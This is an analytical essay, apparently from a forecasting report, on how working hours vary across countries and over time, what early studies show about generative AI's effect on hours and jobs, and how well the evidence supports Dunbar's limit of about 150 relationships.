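Comparing countries at one point in time is another way to see how higher income affects hours. Bick and colleagues used household surveys from 48 countries. The surveys cover a whole year and count all jobs, including unpaid work on family farms.

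| Average for adults aged 15 and over | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 75.3% | 53.7% | 54.9% |
| Hours a week per worker | 38.4 | 41.2 | 34.5 |
| Hours a week per adult | 28.5 | 22.2 | 18.9 |

Adults in poor countries work about 50 percent more hours than adults in rich ones. About three quarters of that gap comes from the share of adults with jobs and a quarter from the length of the working week. Hours per adult are highest in the poorest countries, but hours per worker are highest in middle-income countries, so a forecaster's view of who works the most depends on which measure they use.

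Gethin and Saez disagree with Bick and colleagues about the poorest countries. Using surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's population, Gethin and Saez find that hours per adult are lowest in poor and rich countries and highest in middle-income ones, and that income explains little of the variation. Some of the shortest hours are in France, South Africa and Afghanistan, and some of the longest are in Madagascar, Vietnam and China. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of surveys. When Bick and colleagues added 25 countries whose surveys cover only part of the year, the average for the poorest third fell from 28.5 hours to 26.7.

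Both teams find that age matters a great deal. In Bick and colleagues' data, people aged 55 and over work 21.8 hours a week in the poorest countries and 7.6 in the richest. Among people under 55, weekly hours differ by 4.5 between the poorest and middle-income countries and by 0.8 between the middle-income and richest. Gethin and Saez find a similar pattern and attribute it to schools and pensions. Once they account for these, national income no longer predicts how many hours the young and the old work.

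### Three measures, three stories

Hours per person equal the share of people with jobs multiplied by hours per worker, so the three can move in different directions. Ramey and Francis (2009) reconstructed all three for the United States.

| United States | 1900 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week per worker | 53 | under 38 | about −30% |
| Share of people aged 14+ working or looking for work | 55% | 64% | +16% |
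| Hours a week per person aged 14+ | 27.7 | 23.0 | −17% |
| Hours a week per person aged 25 to 54 | 29.6 | 31.3 | +6% |

All four rows cover the same country over the same century. Paid hours per worker fell by about 15 a week, while paid hours per person of prime working age did not fall.

The prime-age average stayed level because men aged 25 to 54 cut their paid work from 49.4 to 36.8 hours a week while women raised theirs from 7.9 to 26.1. Gethin and Saez find the same pattern in many other countries. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 cut their paid work from about 21 hours a week to 3, but school and homework rose from 6 hours to 24, so the cut gave them almost no extra free time. People aged 65 and over cut their paid work from 19 hours to 4 and gained free time.

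An average that includes children can hide even more. Fajzel and Galbraith (2026), in *Global time use for human-Earth system interactions*, report that the employed share of humanity has stayed at about 40 percent over time, and that people work an average of 2.6 hours a day, counting all ages and all days of the year. That is about 18 hours a week per person. Dividing by the 40 percent who are employed gives about 45 hours per worker.

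Gethin and Saez count only adults. They estimate that 59 percent of them have jobs and work 43 hours a week, which is about 25 hours per adult. If adults make up three quarters of humanity, this is 2.7 hours a day per person. The two estimates therefore agree closely about the present, though one looks much larger.

Fajzel and Galbraith's claim about the past is harder to judge. They presented it in a conference abstract that doesn't give the years the claim covers or how much the share of people employed varied. They also claim only that this share was constant, and hours can fall while it stays the same. If 40 percent of people had jobs in 1800 as well, the yearly hours that WID.world reports would mean that the average person's work fell from about 3.5 hours a day to 2.3.

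A constant employed share is plausible because changes in the population can offset changes in behavior. Suppose children under 15 make up 40 percent of the people in a poor country and 17 percent in a rich one. With the employment rates that Bick and colleagues found, 45 percent of the poor country's people would have jobs and 46 percent of the rich country's, even though the employment rate among adults is 20 percentage points higher in the poor country. Poor countries have more children, while rich countries have more students and pensioners. No known mechanism keeps these differences in balance, so the share could change if populations aged further while retirement ages stayed the same.

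### What to hold fixed

Hours per worker are the worst of the three to hold fixed, because they fell in every industrial country over the past century and a half. They are better treated as a slow trend. If productivity grows 2 percent a year, Boppart and Krusell's rule cuts a 40-hour week by about an hour and a half over ten years, so ignoring the trend would cause only a small error in a ten-year forecast.

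Hours of paid work per person of prime working age are the best candidate for a constant within one country. In the United States, Ramey and Francis's estimates for the start of each decade from 1900 to 2000, and for 2005, all lie between 26.2 and 32.1 hours a week, within about 10 percent of 29. But no single force keeps the average in that range, and it fell from 30.5 hours in 1920 to 26.2 in 1940, after the Great Depression. It also stayed in that range only because women's hours rose as men's fell. American women and men aged 25 to 54 both worked slightly less in 2005 than in 2000. If women's hours have stopped rising and men's continue to fall, the average will fall too.

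Whether a forecaster holds hours fixed or uses Boppart and Krusell's rule matters much more if productivity growth speeds up, because the rule ties hours to output per hour. If a new technology doubled output per hour within ten years, the fixed-hours forecast would still be a 40-hour week, while the forecast under the rule would be 35 hours.

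## Hours of paid work since generative AI

Under Boppart and Krusell's rule, the working week shrinks by about 0.4 percent a year as output per hour grows. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers have looked for signs that AI is changing that pace. Their results seem to contradict each other. Working time fell in a Korean survey, did not change in Danish records, and rose in American time diaries.

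### How much time AI saves

The longest American series comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run every quarter with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Workers used AI in 6.3 percent of all work hours. The time saved rose from 1.4 percent of work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a table in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database. That is about 50 minutes per worker in a 38.5-hour week, counting people who don't use AI as saving nothing.

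These 50 minutes come from asking AI users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Someone who worked 40 hours and would otherwise have needed 42 has saved two hours by this definition, but has still worked 40. The series measures how much more people get done in an hour, not how long they work.

The Census Bureau asked American workers nearly the same question in March 2026. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55 percent had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, and that 70 percent of those had used it in the previous week. These recent users were 38.5 percent of all workers, close to the Fed's figure. Of them, 25 percent saved less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four hours and 15 percent more than four. Another 10 percent saved nothing, and 3 percent needed extra time. Using the midpoint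 of each bracket, and six hours for the top one, gives an average saving of about two hours per recent user and 47 minutes per worker. The two surveys agree well, but both rely on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

Workers differ widely in how much time AI saves them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Nine percent said it saved them eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These shares imply an average saving of at least an hour a week per worker, somewhat more than the Fed's 50 minutes. One reason may be that the Fed's survey groups all savings above four hours into one answer. *AI and Time at Work* also used an online panel of volunteers, though weighted to match the population.

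Time savings also vary by job. FRED's figures put them at about 3.5 to 3.8 percent of hours in computer and mathematical occupations in the first three quarters of 2025, roughly twice the national average at the time. People in the same job also differ greatly in whether they use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, yet no task had an adoption rate above 70 percent. The task itself explained only 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Time savings could therefore keep growing even if the technology didn't improve, as more people learn to use AI in ways some of their colleagues already do.

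### More work or more rest

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have the best data on how hours changed. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, such as software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours through December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT.

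Recorded hours and earnings did not change, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. There was also no effect among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains, who would have had the most room to cut their hours.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving among users at 3 percent. If users had taken all of it as time off, their hours would have fallen by 3 percent compared with non-users, and the drop would have been visible in the records. If they had taken a tenth of it as time off, their hours would have fallen by 0.3 percent, far too little to see. A drop in line with the historical rule would also be too small to see, since a 3 percent rise in output per hour should cut the week by only about 0.6 percent. So the Danish records rule out a sudden shortening of the week, but can't distinguish a fixed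 week from one that is shrinking at its usual pace.

About 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, around 30 percent spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks or more leisure (people could give more than one answer). Some of these other tasks were new. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, and more than a third of new AI-related work was checking AI output and making sure AI use followed the rules. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks, mostly dealing with their students' use of AI.

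Workers also had little reason to choose a shorter week. People tend to work less as they get richer, but Tangermann's *You'll Spit Take When You Hear How Little Time Workers Are Saving* reports that in the 2025 version, only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gains reached workers' pay.

Korean workers seem to have kept more of the saved time for themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked about hours at work, hours worked excluding breaks, and how AI had changed the time each task took. Working time fell by 3.8 percent among workers who had used AI in the previous week, and by 1.4 percent on average across all workers. About half of the users saved almost no time, while some saved more than 20 percent.

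Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the savings primarily as leisure on the job, but their numbers support this only in part. If breaks had taken up a tenth of the time at work, a 3.8 percent cut in active work would free 3.4 percent of total work time. The share of time that users spent resting rose by 1.3 percentage points, so by this rough calculation rest accounted for slightly under two fifths of the saving. The remainder may have gone to other tasks, as in Denmark.

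They also found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved and the change in their output. This is evidence against the idea that workers put all the saved time into producing more of the same, since each percentage point of time saved would then go with about one more point of output. The estimated increase is zero, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval is about 0.3. However, people's guesses about their own output are noisy, and noise pushes such an estimate toward zero. Output may still have grown, because the correlation would also be zero if everybody's output had risen by a tenth regardless of time saved.

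### Evidence for a longer day

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found that AI goes with more work. They used American Time Use Survey diaries from 2004 to 2023, for 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 outside the technology industry. Since the survey doesn't ask about AI, the team gave each occupation an exposure score instead:

1. They took the most cited 1 percent of AI patents from each year, about 9,000 in total.
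2. An OpenAI language model compared each patent with the official task descriptions of about 950 occupations in the same year, and rated the match from 1 to 10.
3. They added up each occupation's ratings over five years and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100.

Computer systems managers and operations research analysts ranked near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers at the bottom. People in an occupation at the 75th percentile of the ranking worked 2.25 hours a week longer than similar people in an occupation at the 25th. The difference shrank to 1.15 hours when the team compared each occupation only with itself over time.

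For generative AI they used a different score, which rates how far ChatGPT could help with an occupation's tasks, and compared diaries from 2022 and 2023. Over that year, the same step up the ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. Jiang and colleagues offer three possible explanations. AI makes each hour of work more valuable, so people work longer; it helps employers monitor staff; and where workers have little bargaining power, the gains go to firms and customers instead of giving workers more time off. The effect was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring, which is consistent with the third explanation.

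There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole difference. An exposure score measures what AI might do in a job, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that other such scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in actual use between occupations. The same team's Equitable Growth column, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, compared with one prediction of 61 percent. The patent score also has little to do with chatbots for most of the twenty years. Some of the highest-scoring technology of the early 2000s was software that completed words as people typed, so the long-run result may mostly reflect computers.

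The size of the 2023 estimate is also hard to believe. In late 2024, American workers used AI for 4.1 percent of their work hours, or about 1.6 hours in a 38.5-hour week. A rise of 3.75 hours in 2023 would be more than twice the time the average worker spent using AI a year later. This is not impossible, since use was higher in exposed jobs, but anything else that affected office and manual jobs differently between 2022 and 2023, such as the tail end of the pandemic, would produce the same pattern.

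A study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye also suggests that AI lengthens the working day. They spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. Ye observed people at work and attended meetings, and the researchers held more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts of the Berkeley business school that employees took on tasks that would once have belonged to somebody else, ran several AI processes at once, and sent prompts at lunch or in the evening, though nobody had ordered them to. They enjoyed the momentum while working, but looking back, some described themselves as busier and less able to switch off.

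The study shows how workdays could get longer, but not how often they do or by how much, because it had no comparison company and didn't count hours. The company was also in the industry that Jiang and colleagues left out. The proposed mechanism is that faster work raises expectations, and national findings from Lazer and colleagues are consistent with it. At workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66 percent of workers said their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25 percent where only a few people use it.

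The other source is computer records from ActivTrak, which sells software for tracking employees' activity. ActivTrak compared 9,140 office workers, and Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that the workdays of AI users spanned up to 90 minutes more. The span is the time from start to finish, so a single prompt at 9 p.m. can add hours to it but only a minute of work. Busy people may also be more likely to use AI.

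### Do the studies conflict?

Most of the studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different parts of the same week. The table shows one imaginary office worker before and after adopting AI. The worker saves 1.4 hours on existing tasks, spends some of that time on new tasks and some on breaks, and sends a few prompts in the evening.

| Hours a week | Before AI | With AI | Who would notice |
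|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tasks | 36.0 | 34.6 | Suh and Oh |
| New or additional tasks | 0 | 0.9 | Humlum and Vestergaard's survey |
| Breaks at work | 4.0 | 4.5 | Suh and Oh |
| Recorded hours | 40.0 | 40.0 | Humlum and Vestergaard's records |
| Prompts in the evening | 0 | 0.5 | Ranganathan and Ye, and time diaries |
| Recorded hours plus evening work | 40.0 | 40.5 | Time diaries |

The worker saves nearly 4 percent on existing tasks and rests more, but works half an hour longer under an unchanged contract. A reporter could truthfully write that AI had shortened, lengthened or not changed this person's working time.

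Jiang and colleagues' estimate of 3.75 hours is out of line with the others in this table. It is about a tenth of the average work week, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard rule out anything above 2 percent. Unrecorded evening work could explain part of the gap, as could weaker protection for workers in the United States. The designs also differ. Humlum and Vestergaard compare users with non-users in the same occupations, which would not detect an increase in workload that AI caused for everyone in a profession, including non-users. A comparison between occupations would detect it. The ten percent of non-using teachers with new tasks show that such spillovers exist, but they would have to be very large to add half a working day to everyone's week.

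The studies of working time agree that AI has not meaningfully shortened the working week. The Danish study deserves the most weight because it identifies who used AI and takes hours from records rather than from memory. Users seem to have filled the saved time with other work, much as households did after they got washing machines. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports from a Gallup survey that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes.

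All this evidence is about AI used as an assistant. The American diaries end in 2023, the Danish records in 2024 and the Korean survey in June 2025, before AI agents could finish much work by themselves.

### Jobs are a separate question

A forecaster can't tell from stable hours per worker how many people will have jobs. Job losses can even raise the average. Suppose a firm has 90 experienced employees who work 40 hours a week and 10 juniors who work 30, for an average of 39. If AI takes over the juniors' tasks and the firm lets them go, the average rises to 40, while total hours fall by about 8 percent.

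American employment totals show no sign of mass job loss so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). If employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts, about one worker in fifty would have lost their job. Unemployment would have risen visibly unless most of those people found other jobs or stopped looking. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, most firms in and around Missouri and Arkansas expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all in the next year, and were using it to produce more with the workers they had.

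If AI reduces employment, new graduates may notice first, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) finds no discernible fall in total employment.

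Two studies suggest that something other than AI may explain the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Humlum and Vestergaard could test the link more directly, because they knew which Danish workplaces encouraged the use of chatbots. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at those workplaces than at others.

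That is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm adopts chatbots and then stops hiring juniors. Other accounts remain possible. For example, a firm might hold back on hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, whether or not it has adopted any. The Danish records also end in December 2024, while the American gap is measured with later data. It is still unsettled whether AI is reducing employment among young people, and stable hours among people who already have jobs don't answer that question.

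### One forecast under three assumptions

Suppose AI doubles output per hour within ten years in a country with 1,000 adults, of whom 600 have jobs and work 40 hours a week. The first forecast holds hours per worker and the number of jobs fixed. The second applies Boppart and Krusell's rule to hours, with the exponent of 0.2 used earlier. The third assumes that total work falls as much as in the second, but because employers employ fewer people.

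| | Today | Hours per worker fixed | Hours fall at the historical rate | Share employed falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 600 | 600 | 600 | 522 |
| Hours a week per worker | 40 | 40 | 34.8 | 40 |
| Hours a week per adult | 24 | 24 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Output compared with today | 1 | 2 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

Hours per worker are the same in the first and third forecasts, although 78 people have no job in the third. Hours per adult are the same in the second and third, although everybody gains five free hours a week in the second and a small group loses its wages in the third. Both figures are therefore needed to tell which forecast is coming true.

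The second forecast assumes that rising output caused the past decline in hours. If labor laws caused it instead, hours might keep falling by 0.4 percent a year regardless of AI, which would make the week 38.4 hours long after ten years.

The doubling is an assumption, and current data point to a much slower rise. The share of work hours that Americans save with AI has been growing by about half a percentage point a year. If that continued in a straight line for ten years, the share would go from 2.2 to about 7 percent, and AI would have raised output per hour by only 5 percent. The historical rule would then shorten the week by about 25 minutes. If the same loss of work came through fewer jobs instead, 6 of the 600 would lose theirs. At that speed the choice of assumption hardly matters. A straight line is probably too cautious, though, because many workers have yet to adopt AI and it is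 improving fast.

The third forecast could also be far worse than the table shows, because it assumes that people buy 74 percent more goods and services. If they wanted no more than today, 300 workers would be enough. Demand has usually grown when machines made things cheaper, and growing demand creates work as long as each unit of output takes some human time. The clerk from the beginning, who needs two minutes per letter with AI, can fill the old hour by writing thirty letters. If an AI agent reads and answers the letters alone, more letters give the clerk no more work, and a forecaster can't infer from the length of the clerk's working day whether the job will still exist.

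## The claim that people can keep about 150 relationships

The popular version of Dunbar's number is that nobody can keep up more than about 150 stable relationships. This combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that brain size limits how many relationships a person can manage, that the limit is about 150, and that relationships take time, which is scarce. Forecasters need to know which of these are true, because ways of keeping in touch that take less time would raise a limit set by time but not one set by the brain.

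### From primate brains to human groups

Monkeys and apes have to keep track of who is allied with whom. Dunbar argued in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* that the number of neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can follow at once. Dunbar (1993) used this argument in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* to predict how many relationships people can follow.

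1. For 36 genera of primates (a genus is a group of closely related species), he took the average group size, N, and the neocortex ratio, CR, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain.
2. He fitted a line to the logarithms of both: log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log CR. The line accounted for 76 percent of the variation in group size.
3. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimeters, which gives a ratio of 4.1.
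4. With that ratio, log N is 2.17 and N is 147.8.

Dunbar gave a 95 percent interval of 100 to 231 for the predicted group size. Other measures of brain size led to predictions between 108 and 249. The slope is steep, so a 10 percent higher neocortex ratio would raise the predicted group size by 38 percent. The human ratio is higher than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extrapolate beyond the data. He acknowledged that statisticians frown on this and called the exercise exploratory.

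He then looked for human groups of about this size, starting with hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators, whose way of life he thought closest to that of early humans. Their groups came in three sizes. Overnight camps averaged 38 people and tribes 1,155. Villages and clans fell in between, averaging 148 people in the nine societies with accurate counts and ranging from 90 to 222.

Dunbar found similar numbers elsewhere. Neolithic villages in Mesopotamia had about 150 to 200 inhabitants. The Hutterites, a religious group that farms communally in North America, split a community when it reaches 150 people, because peer pressure doesn't keep order in larger ones. The smallest independent unit in modern armies, the company, has 100 to 200 soldiers.

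This test was easy to pass because Dunbar asked only whether any kind of group had the predicted size. The list also included camps and tribes, so a prediction of 40 or 1,200 would have found a match too. The villages and clans varied less in size than the camps or tribes did, which is better evidence for an internal limit, but the data come from few societies. The size of a group also differs from the number of relationships each member has, since soldiers, for example, have families and friends outside their company.

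### Grooming, talking and circles of friends

Dunbar's argument about time is separate from the one about brains. Monkeys and apes maintain their alliances by grooming each other, and species that live in larger groups spend more time on it. From 22 species, Dunbar derived a second formula:

percentage of the day spent grooming = −0.772 + 0.287 × group size

By this formula, members of a group of 148 would have to groom for 42 percent of the day. The highest figure recorded for any species was 19 percent, and Dunbar thought primates could groom for at most about 20 percent of the day, enough for a group of about 72. He concluded that human ancestors needed a way to bond that took less time, and that language provided it, because people can talk to several others at once and while doing something else. To support groups of 148 rather than the chimpanzees' 54 or so, a speaker would have to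 reach 2.8 times as many partners as a groomer, who has one at a time. A conversation should therefore include about four people, counting the speaker. Dunbar and a colleague found an average of 3.4 people per conversation in a university refectory.

If Robin Dunbar is right that language raised the number of relationships people have time for by making bonding more efficient, that limit can't be permanent.

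*Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (Dunbar, 2025) describes a person's relationships as nested circles of about 5 close friends, 15 best friends, 50 good friends and 150 friends of any kind. Family members make up around half of each circle. Outside these four circles are roughly 500 acquaintances and 1,500 familiar faces. Each circle is about three times the size of the one before.

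Keeping someone in the closest circle of 5 takes contact at least once a week, in the circle of 15 at least once a month, and in the circle of 150 at least once a year. With less contact, emotional closeness declines measurably within a few months, though a friend from the inner circles takes about three years to drop out of the 150 altogether. Family relationships weaken less than friendships when contact drops.

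### A range from 4 to 520

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the derivation with more data, using neocortex volumes and group sizes for 71 primate species and whole-brain measures for up to 142. They also accounted for how closely the species are related. Ten species of macaque, for example, may have inherited both large brains and large groups from the same ancestor, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the two go together.

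They used two statistical methods. Generalized least squares finds the line with the smallest errors, accounting for how closely the species are related. The Bayesian method calculates how probable each line is, given the data. The table shows the predicted average human group size, with the 95 percent interval in brackets.

| Brain measure | Species | Bayesian method | Generalized least squares |
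|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, with the rest of the brain as a separate variable | 71 | 69 (4–292) | 16 (2–128) |
| Neocortex divided by the rest of the brain | 71 | 109 (5–520) | 42 (5–336) |
| Brain weight, with body weight | 142 | 80 (4–330) | 24 (3–176) |
| Brain volume, with body weight | 126 | 79 (4–335) | 24 (3–178) |

The Bayesian estimates run from 69 to 109, with intervals that together cover 4 to 520. The least-squares estimates run from 16 to 42, with intervals that together cover 2 to 336. Lindenfors and colleagues consider the Bayesian estimate of 69 the best test of Dunbar's original idea.

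The wide intervals undermine the figure of 150 more than the point estimates do. A difference between 69 and 150 might result from the choice of data. But if the human average could be anywhere from 4 to 520, the data on other primates are consistent with a human group of 5, 15, 50, 150 or 500, which covers most of Dunbar's circles. The figure could still be right, but nobody could have derived it from the brains of other primates alone. The Swedish Tax Authority once reorganized its offices to keep them below 150 people, but these intervals would have justified almost any other limit as well.

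Lindenfors and colleagues add that the regression predicts an average, while people quote Dunbar's number as a maximum. In 1993, Dunbar defended treating the average as a limit. He argued that primate groups grow until they split, so the largest groups on record are close to collapse and the average is a better guide to the size a species can sustain. That may be reasonable for monkeys, but it does not imply that a person with 150 friends cannot keep another.

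### Dunbar's reply

In *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts* (2021), Dunbar accused the Stockholm team of an elementary statistical error. Ordinary least squares assumes that the values on the horizontal axis, here brain size, are exact. If they contain errors, the fitted line is too flat, and because humans are at the far right of the graph, it predicts too small a group for them. He recommended reduced major axis regression, which he had used in 1993 and which allows for errors on both axes. He wrote that, on the same data, least squares predicts a group size of 71 and his method predicts 158.

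Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), added that primates fall into four "grades", each with its own steeper line. The line for apes and humans predicts 152, and a line fitted to the apes alone predicts 140. They also pointed out that an estimate of 16 for humans is smaller than the average group size in a third of all other primate species, which is a good reason to distrust the lowest figures in the table.

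Reduced major axis regression can overcorrect, however. The weaker the correlation between two quantities, the more this method steepens the line, whatever the cause. If group sizes vary because species face different predators and food supplies, and not because their brains were measured badly, the steeper line exaggerates the effect of the brain. Lindenfors and his coauthors raised the same objection in The Conversation and applied the method to their own data. It predicted a human group of 290, or 404 when they included only monkeys and apes.

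| Data and method | Predicted human group |
|---|---|
| 36 genera, reduced major axis (1993) | 148 |
| All primates, ordinary least squares (2023) | 82 |
| All primates, reduced major axis (2023) | 139 |
| Band of apes and humans, ordinary least squares (2023) | 152 |
| Apes alone, ordinary least squares (2023) | 140 |
| Stockholm data, all primates, reduced major axis | 290 |
| Stockholm data, monkeys and apes, reduced major axis | 404 |

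The Stockholm team presented 290 and 404 to show that each change of data or method produces a new number, not to propose new limits.

Dunbar and Shultz also objected to the width of the intervals. When an ordinary line is fitted to their own data, it probably lies between 55 and 120 at human brain size, while a single case may fall between 26 and 251. They argue for the narrower interval because the aim is to predict the human average, not the range of individual people. But each point on the graph is already the average of a whole species, and species do not lie exactly on the line. Chimpanzees, for example, live in groups of about 54, whereas the 1993 equation predicts 62.5. Humans may lie off the line too, so the wider interval is the right one.

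The two sides also disagree about whether group size explains primate brain size at all. Some studies have found that diet predicts brain size better. Dunbar and Shultz reply that a species needs a good diet to support a large brain, but that this does not make food the reason it evolved one. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* makes the same defense. Even if they are right about evolution, their argument does not establish how many relationships humans can keep.

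Dunbar's other defense uses only evidence from people, so it holds even if the primate data are worthless. He and Shultz cite 24 samples of human communities and personal networks, from villages to phone and Facebook records, with an average size of 154 and a range from 72 to 250. But they also use that average to decide which regression line is correct, so the line can't independently confirm the average.

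### How many people does a person know?

Other researchers have estimated the size of personal networks and reached very different numbers. A common method is to ask respondents how many people they know with particular first names. If 1 percent of the population has those names and a respondent knows six such people, the estimate is 600 acquaintances.

*Segregation in Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust* (DiPrete, Gelman and colleagues, 2011) used this method with data from the 2006 General Social Survey to estimate that the median American knows 550 people. The middle half of the population knows between about 400 and 800.

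Estimates of how many people someone knows depend heavily on memory. In *Comparing two methods for estimating network size*, McCarty, Killworth and colleagues found that two ways of questioning a national American sample gave very similar averages, around 290. Other researchers later reanalyzed the same survey and got a median of 610. They corrected for forgotten acquaintances and relied more on rare names, because people forget more of their acquaintances with common names. Someone who knows 600 people should know about 11 Michaels, but the average respondent reported fewer than five. Both original methods depended on memory, so their agreement did not reveal the problem.

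In Ukraine, *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’* reports an average of 206 or 239 people, depending on which groups the researchers used to calculate it. Individual estimates ranged from 0 to 1,261.

Much of the variation comes from the definition of a relationship.

| Who counts | Typical number |
|---|---|
| People with whom an American has discussed important matters in the past six months | 2 to 3 |
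| People an American feels very close to | 15 |
| People an American feels somewhat close to | 35 |
| Dunbar's friends and family, with a shared history and mutual obligations | 150 |
| People an Iranian knows by name and face, has contacted in the past year and could easily reach | 308 |
| People an American knows, estimated from first names | 550 |

*Estimating the prevalence alcohol use disorder and relapse risks in Kermanshah Province* takes the Iranian figure from an earlier study. *From hidden populations to social structure* (Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski, 2026) reviews 301 publications on this kind of counting and reports that the results depend strongly on what "knowing someone" means. It also notes that the inventors of the method warned in 1989 that "personal network size is not a constant."

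These counts do not refute Dunbar, who says his number applies to "quality relationships, not to acquaintances". He expects about 500 acquaintances, which is close to the American estimate. The 15 very close and 35 somewhat close ties also add up to about 50, the size of another of his circles.

But almost any count would fit one of the circles. They roughly triple at each step, so any number between 5 and 1,500 is within a factor of about 1.8 of one of them. The figure of 290 is almost exactly halfway between 150 and 500 in proportional terms. To test the claim properly, a researcher would have to decide who counts as a friend before counting, then check whether the number of contacts drops off sharply near 150 and not at 100 or 250.

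People may differ in how they divide their effort among the circles. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on Dunbar’s numbers*, asked 906 people how they divide their energy among the 5, the 15 and the 150, and found large differences from person to person. The survey explained Dunbar's circles to the participants first, so it can't show whether the circles exist.

### A limit of the brain or a limit of time?

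Comparisons between individuals are better evidence about whether the brain limits the number of relationships than comparisons between species. Dunbar cites more than a dozen brain-imaging studies in which people or monkeys with larger social networks also had larger networks of brain regions for managing relationships. These studies make a link between brains and friendships plausible, but they do not show whether a larger brain region allows more friends or an active social life enlarges the region. They also do not establish a maximum number of relationships.

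Community size is also weak evidence of a brain limit, because formal roles let people live and work in groups far larger than the number of people each of them knows well. An anthropologist who studied farming communities in New Guinea concluded that kinship held them together up to about 150 people, and that larger ones needed formal roles.

The figure of 150 has the least support as a ceiling for individuals. Dunbar's own data on personal networks have a 95 percent range of 58 to 238, so some people keep four times as many relationships as others. If all humans shared a limit of 150, many would have slightly fewer than that and hardly anyone would have 200. The figure is defensible as a rough average for one definition of friendship.

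The time limit has better support, because there is evidence that people who add relationships in one place give them up in another. People from large extended families have fewer friends. In a study of print shops from the 1960s, the chance that a worker had friends at work stopped rising once a shop had 90 to 150 employees, though the sample included few large shops. In a study of about 38,000 Europeans over 50, people with five friends were the least likely to develop symptoms of depression over the next two years. People with three volunteer activities did about as well, but people with both five friends and three activities did as badly as those with too many friends. Dunbar attributes this to spreading their time too thinly. People with many friends and activities may also differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

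The minimum contact that Dunbar gives for each circle allows a rough calculation of what it costs.

| People | Minimum contact with each | Contacts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 5 | Once a week | 260 |
| Next 10 | Once a month | 120 |
| Next 135 | Once a year | 135 |
| Total: 150 | | 515 |

That is about 1.4 contacts a day. Americans spend 35 minutes a day on socializing and communicating, which would allow about 25 minutes per contact. At that length, contacting five more close friends once a week would take another 18 minutes a day, while contacting another 150 distant friends once a year would take only 10.

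The calculation leaves out contact above the minimum and shared meals, though a dinner for six lets each person maintain five friendships at once. Still, half of the contacts go to the closest five people. Limited time therefore explains well why people have few close friends, but it poorly explains why the outer circle should end at 150 instead of 300.

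## Close friends under phones and social media

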